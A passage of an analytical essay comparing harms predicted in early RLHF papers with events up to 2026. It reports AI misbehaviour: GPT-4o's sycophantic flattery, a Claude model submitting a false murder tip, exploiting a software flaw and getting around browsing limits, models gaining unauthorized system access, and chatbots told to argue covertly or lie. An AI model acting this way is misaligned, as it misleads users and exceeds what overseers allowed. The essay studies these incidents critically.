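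If company interests were the main cause, academics should have been noticeably more open than company researchers. The 2020 statements show little sign of this. Ashurst and colleagues found that the common themes were fairly consistent across affiliations. Authors from industry alone declined to write a statement slightly less often than academics (7% against 11%), though the 7% represents only eight papers. This is a weak test, since a third of all papers had authors from both groups and academics often depend on industry for jobs and funding.

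The preference-learning papers are mixed evidence on whether researchers avoided points that reflected badly on their employers. Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues did print such points when they discussed centralized power and private companies' control of AI. But Anthropic's complaint about commercial secrecy was mostly about what other organizations did, whereas a warning about racing would have applied to Anthropic too.

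No internal email or draft shows a company removing such a warning, so this explanation remains a suspicion. Papers everywhere usually left out rivalry, so the conventions of the genre seem to explain most of that omission. They don't fully explain why the papers left out faster progress. The best-supported additional explanation is a belief that the effect was small, which company interests may have made more comfortable to hold.

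### ChatGPT and the race that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free website for talking to the model. It had trained the model with RLHF, using much the same method as for InstructGPT. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, with about 13 million visitors a day. Its analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

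Other companies responded within weeks. On January 23, 2023, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, and Microsoft presented a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot the next day. On March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic opened access to its assistant, Claude. A week later, Google began letting the public use Bard.

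These dates leave little doubt that ChatGPT intensified competition, but they don't show how much of its success was due to RLHF, which is what Christiano and his critics disagreed about.

The critic who had argued about RLHF for two years was baffled by the claim that RLHF didn't matter much to revenue. The critic thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. The critic also thought imitation training would have been a poor substitute, because it gives developers less control over what a chatbot says, and earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or controversial things.

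Christiano replied that the interface mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary people and made it easy to try, whereas its earlier models were mainly for software developers. The underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another participant pointed out that OpenAI's API had already offered a model that followed instructions, and it hadn't attracted similar attention.

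Two models in OpenAI's API gave some evidence of how much RLHF added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and trained the later text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest improvement. The two models may also have differed in other ways, such as their training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

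The API's history is also weaker evidence for the interface's importance than it first appears. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, only a few days before ChatGPT, so the public had almost no time to react to such a model before the chat interface arrived. One person who had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation found it unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

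Part of the disagreement is about what counts as RLHF. The older model didn't use reinforcement learning, but it learned from human ratings of its answers. Christiano has a good case on whether reinforcement learning made ChatGPT a success, but the critic's position is much stronger on whether ChatGPT depended on the broader practice of training on human judgments. Both the model that people used and its closest rival were trained that way.

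### Would somebody else have built it?

Christiano insisted that RLHF was going to happen sooner or later. He thought that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. The critic was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided working on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. The critic also said that, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI, no lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

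That leaves out DeepMind, which published GopherCite and Sparrow in 2022. But DeepMind was hardly an independent case either, since it had co-written the 2017 paper and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback, had since moved there. The two academic groups' work in 2019 is better evidence for Christiano's view, though it doesn't show that they would have applied the method to a model like GPT-3 as early as OpenAI did.

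Even if the method was inevitable, its timing could matter. Christiano relied on this point, since he thought that developing RLHF early had let researchers start on harder problems sooner. If the early work brought forward the benefits, it presumably brought forward some of the commercial effects too.

He also found another argument against the value of his work more compelling. Most of the methods meant to build on RLHF, such as debate, had not worked well with models as large as GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later ones. He had expected them to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than they needed. The researchers could therefore have worked on other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF. If so, starting early improved safety less than he had hoped, which makes the downsides harder to justify, even if they were small.

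### A test case from Microsoft

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. The critic took this as support for their argument. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained the chatbot on example conversations without RLHF, and the critic argued from this guess that the next-best method produced something too unreliable to sell. The two methods might differ only modestly in average scores on non-adversarial tests, but the difference could be decisive for a company whose users are actively trying to make its product misbehave.

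Christiano's side reasonably answered that Microsoft seemed to have trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that better models trained without RLHF did not. The chatbot could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find. Too much was different for a clean comparison, and nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it.

### How far apart the two sides were

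The argument about $10 billion was partly a misunderstanding. The critic was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside companies like Google, and estimated the total at roughly $200–500 billion a year. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition. Once this was clear, he said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had increased the total by 2–5%.

They then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano's estimate was 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic's was 8 to 16. The critic's was higher partly because the new money was more likely to go towards general-purpose AI than towards narrow applications, and partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made racing much worse. The critic was at least as worried about the number of companies in the race as about the lost time, and considered Microsoft and Google less careful than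 the labs that had been leading until then.

Both sets of figures are guesses about the effect of a product launch, so the share due to the research papers must be smaller. They also measure only time, and a few weeks may describe the effect poorly if the main change was that large companies began to release systems faster and found it harder to slow down together.

The papers left out an effect that was minor by Christiano's figures but among the more important ones by the critic's. Either way, they could have mentioned it honestly in a sentence or two, including any uncertainty. They did mention other risks that were just as speculative, such as Anthropic's worry about trivializing language.

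## How the effects the authors named compare with events up to 2026

The harms the authors named were mostly predictions, and by late 2026 there was evidence on several of them. But models also became much stronger after 2022, so a harm that has since appeared may have little to do with preference learning. The role of preference learning is easiest to judge when a developer changed what it rewarded, saw the model behave differently, and then undid the change.

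### The update that users liked

When OpenAI announced WebGPT in 2021, it warned that the model tended to reinforce users' existing beliefs. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that went much further. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

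OpenAI's training, which uses several reward signals at once, partly explains the sycophancy. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, among other things. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

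An increase in model capability can't explain a change that appeared and disappeared within a week, so this is good evidence that the training caused it. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up data in particular was responsible, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI said only that, in its "early assessment", each change may have contributed.

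Users' approval was real, so this wasn't over-optimization in the usual sense. In a small trial before the release, people seemed to like the new version. The mistake was to treat approval in the moment as the goal. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Unlike the trained labelers of the 2020 paper, users who press a button after reading a flattering reply have no instructions to judge its quality, so their feedback is not much better evidence of quality than a click.

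Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and it went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. Bai and colleagues had warned in the Constitutional AI paper that having fewer people observe a model before release is a drawback. In this case the testers did notice a problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to its metrics.

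The closest earlier warnings were about other companies. Ouyang and colleagues described a customer that wants users to spend as much time as possible on its platform, and Anthropic's April 2022 paper raised concerns about businesses that optimize for engagement. In 2025 OpenAI made a similar mistake with its own product, GPT-4o, apparently without meaning to. The post *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and later left OpenAI, as saying that using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

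### Dependence

The 2020 paper also warned that someone could use human feedback to make people dependent on the technology. The GPT-4o update shows how this could happen without malice, since a model that learns to please its users may also learn to keep them coming back. OpenAI listed "emotional over-reliance" among the safety concerns that sycophancy raises, but it gave no figures, and the update doesn't show that anyone became dependent.

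More than four years after its own researchers had named dependence as a risk, OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the checks it runs before releasing a model. It also wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier and hadn't treated as a primary focus.

Even good data on heavy chatbot use would be hard to interpret. People may rely on a chatbot because it answers their questions well, or because it tells them what they want to hear, which would be evidence against the training signal. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to give people versions of one model trained on different signals and track their use for months.

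### Better than debating champions, at least in text

Stiennon and colleagues, whose own models could summarize Reddit posts, also warned that human feedback could make models more persuasive and so help people manipulate others' beliefs. By 2026, persuasion was one of the best-studied abilities of AI systems.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or a model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed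 for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted participants' ratings by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. This didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

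In the last experiment, a model and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

When the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

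The 2020 authors were right that such models were coming, but it's less clear that human feedback makes them persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage mainly to the number of factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation, about 37 on average, or 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Speed and broad knowledge come mostly from the underlying model and the hardware. Preference learning probably helps the model stick to the side it has been told to argue instead of drifting away from it, as GPT-3 often did. The study didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show how much each factor contributes.

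Persuasiveness also varies between developers' models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, although the company's 2022 paper had singled out persuasion as a worrying commercial use.

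### Eight weeks of hints

In those experiments, people agreed to talk about politics. The kind of manipulation the 2020 paper described would more likely happen without the user's agreement. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something much closer to that.

Researchers built a chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks to get comfortable with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different versions for eight weeks. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other versions had no such instructions, but at the end some of their users had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

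The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it roughly ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that if the policy had been on a ballot, the campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the conversation by 21. The estimate for the campaign was too uncertain to rule out zero.

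The campaign struggled to reach people. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even among users who heard the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect of these passing remarks was only 0.068, much weaker than that of a long argument.

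Users of the secretly persuasive version were slightly more likely to say that the service was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would probably lose more of them.

Velez and colleagues took opening messages from 437 of these conversations, generated replies under both the secret and the openly persuasive instructions, and scored them with an open-source reward model. The secretly persuasive replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones. This rough test suggests that ordinary preference training makes a chatbot less inclined to lecture its users. The 2020 warning was about someone deliberately rewarding persuasion, and the experiment doesn't rule that out, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. They note earlier evidence that special training can make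 a model more persuasive.

In *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, written at MIT about three months after ChatGPT's release, Liu (2023) expected RLHF to help propagandists refine their messages faster and target them better. But Liu also anticipated the problem of reach, noting that a campaign needs money and technical infrastructure to spread its messages, which limits its scale. None of the 2020–2022 impact statements considered that limit when they warned of misinformation.

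*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. This absence is informative because campaigns and intelligence agencies have had access to capable models for some time. But evidence would also be absent if some campaigns had worked undetected, so I wouldn't give it too much weight.

### Convincing falsehoods

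Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at writing convincing misinformation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and told it that it could lie.

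The models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. People whom the model had argued towards a theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whom it had argued away from one. This casts doubt on the hope that users' ratings will keep a model honest.

Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether people felt the persuader had lied to them. Nakano and colleagues had predicted that people would trust authoritative-looking answers too much, and they worried most about citations. These results fit the prediction, although neither study tested citations.

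Developers or users who wanted a remedy had a fairly simple one. An instruction to give only accurate information made the models far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later correction undid the damage. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote them. This suggests that InstructGPT's obedience to harmful instructions was an avoidable result of training choices. The warning was accurate about the method and about InstructGPT, but less accurate as a claim about all later models.

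### A form on a police website

Nakano and colleagues imagined WebGPT filling in a web form to edit a Wikipedia article and then citing its own edit. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* listed "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" as one of four kinds of unwanted behavior. In the other three, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool.

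The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a page with a tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

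The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later, and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases it had found as minimal, but it had reported more serious cases that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

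WebGPT was right that forms were a risk and that caution was needed before a model is released. Its account of how harm would happen was wrong, or at least too elaborate. It described training that rewards an edit the model first made by chance, but the false tip can be explained without such training. Anthropic had asked for example tasks, and filling in a form is an obvious thing to do on a page that has one.

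The WebGPT paper also expected trouble from a model capable enough to get around its limits. WebGPT's limits were built into its software, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had written instructions not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic said these instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so the model didn't have to get around them in this case.

How much preference learning contributed to this is hard to establish. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback among the techniques used to train the model. The training therefore didn't prevent the false tip, but its use doesn't show that it caused the tip. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. A system rewarded for completing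 tasks could plausibly learn this whether the reward comes from people or programs.

Anthropic applied something like the WebGPT paper's burden-of-proof rule after Claude bypassed site limits in internal tests. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

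### Open models and companies that decide

Ouyang and colleagues described a choice between releasing a model openly, which makes misuse hard to prevent, and keeping control of it, which concentrates power. Each developer can make this choice, but developers have chosen differently, so society now lives with the drawbacks of both.

A refusal like GPT-5.2's protects people only from those who have no other model to use. The chatbot service that Velez and colleagues built ran on Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic controls, and DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In a separate test of overt persuasion about basic income, DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, each give or take about 0.2. DeepSeek was probably somewhat less persuasive, but its effect was still large, and its developer can't cut off someone who uses a downloaded copy to run a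 propaganda campaign.

Later events also support the concern about concentrated power. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of what companies that control chatbots could do deliberately and more subtly. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everybody had equal access to the best models, the suppliers would still decide which positions those models argue for. This power doesn't come from preference learning, since a company can change a chatbot's instructions without retraining it. But such a change has more effect on a model that reliably follows its instructions, which is what InstructGPT was trained to do.

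Liu saw the same dilemma in 2023 but was more hopeful about access. Liu expected RLHF to spread AI to poorer countries, because smaller models could now do the work of larger ones, and to improve privacy by reducing the need for data. The expectation about access was reasonable, though Liu also warned that only rich companies could afford large sets of human judgments. The expectation about privacy looks mistaken, because RLHF created a new use for user data, such as the customer prompts used to train InstructGPT and the thumbs-up ratings used to train GPT-4o.

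In one sentence of an otherwise optimistic paper, Liu also wrote that RLHF could "hasten progress towards dangerous AI capabilities". Most of the researchers who developed the method had not written such a warning.

### Jobs

Stiennon and colleagues accepted some responsibility for making it more likely that many jobs would be automated. Liu disagreed in part, expecting RLHF to automate tedious or dangerous tasks but not whole jobs.

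The experiment with fundraisers compared a model with people in their own line of work. The 18 fundraisers, whom the researchers paid £140 an hour, came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. In the experiment, the model raised three times as much as they did. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that organizations could use AI to replace the persuaders they employ in text-based campaigns, and not merely to help them. The experiment took place entirely in typed conversation, where the model's speed matters most. It shows that a model can do part of a job well, but it measured donations rather than employment, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a job.

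Even a clear fall in employment wouldn't show how much preference training had contributed to it. A company that replaces a worker with an AI system relies on a large pretrained model, preference training that makes the model usable, and years of other improvements. If any one of these were missing, the system might not be good enough to replace the worker, so there's no obvious way to divide the responsibility among them.

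The 2020 paper said the harm would depend on whether governments adopted suitable policies. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied one such policy, basic income, as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Basic income was also the policy that Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue about.

### Which warnings could have been wrong

Some of these warnings are easier to test than others. Nakano and colleagues named an action, a route and a stage of development. Their example would now look fanciful if models with web access had never submitted a form that they shouldn't have, and it is specific enough that readers can also see which part was wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' claim that models that follow instructions better are easier to misuse is almost as easy to test, and they had already measured this effect in their own model.

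The 2020 warning that human feedback would make it easier to train manipulative models is hard to judge against later events, because it didn't specify how persuasive the models would be or whether this would matter outside a laboratory. In 2026, someone who had expected models that could beat champion debaters and someone who had expected little effect on ordinary users could both claim to have been right.

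The warning about jobs was almost impossible to prove wrong, because "increasing the likelihood" of automation is compatible with any employment figures and the authors gave no occupation, number or date. Readers could have checked a more specific prediction, such as that employers would soon pay fewer people to write summaries.

Anthropic's worry about trivializing language is even vaguer, and it's hard to think of an observation that would count against it. Most of the predicted benefits are also hard to test. Liu considered seven areas of society and judged that RLHF would do more good than harm, but gave no way to combine the effects across those areas. The developers' own hopes, such as bringing AI closer to human well-being, were no easier to check.
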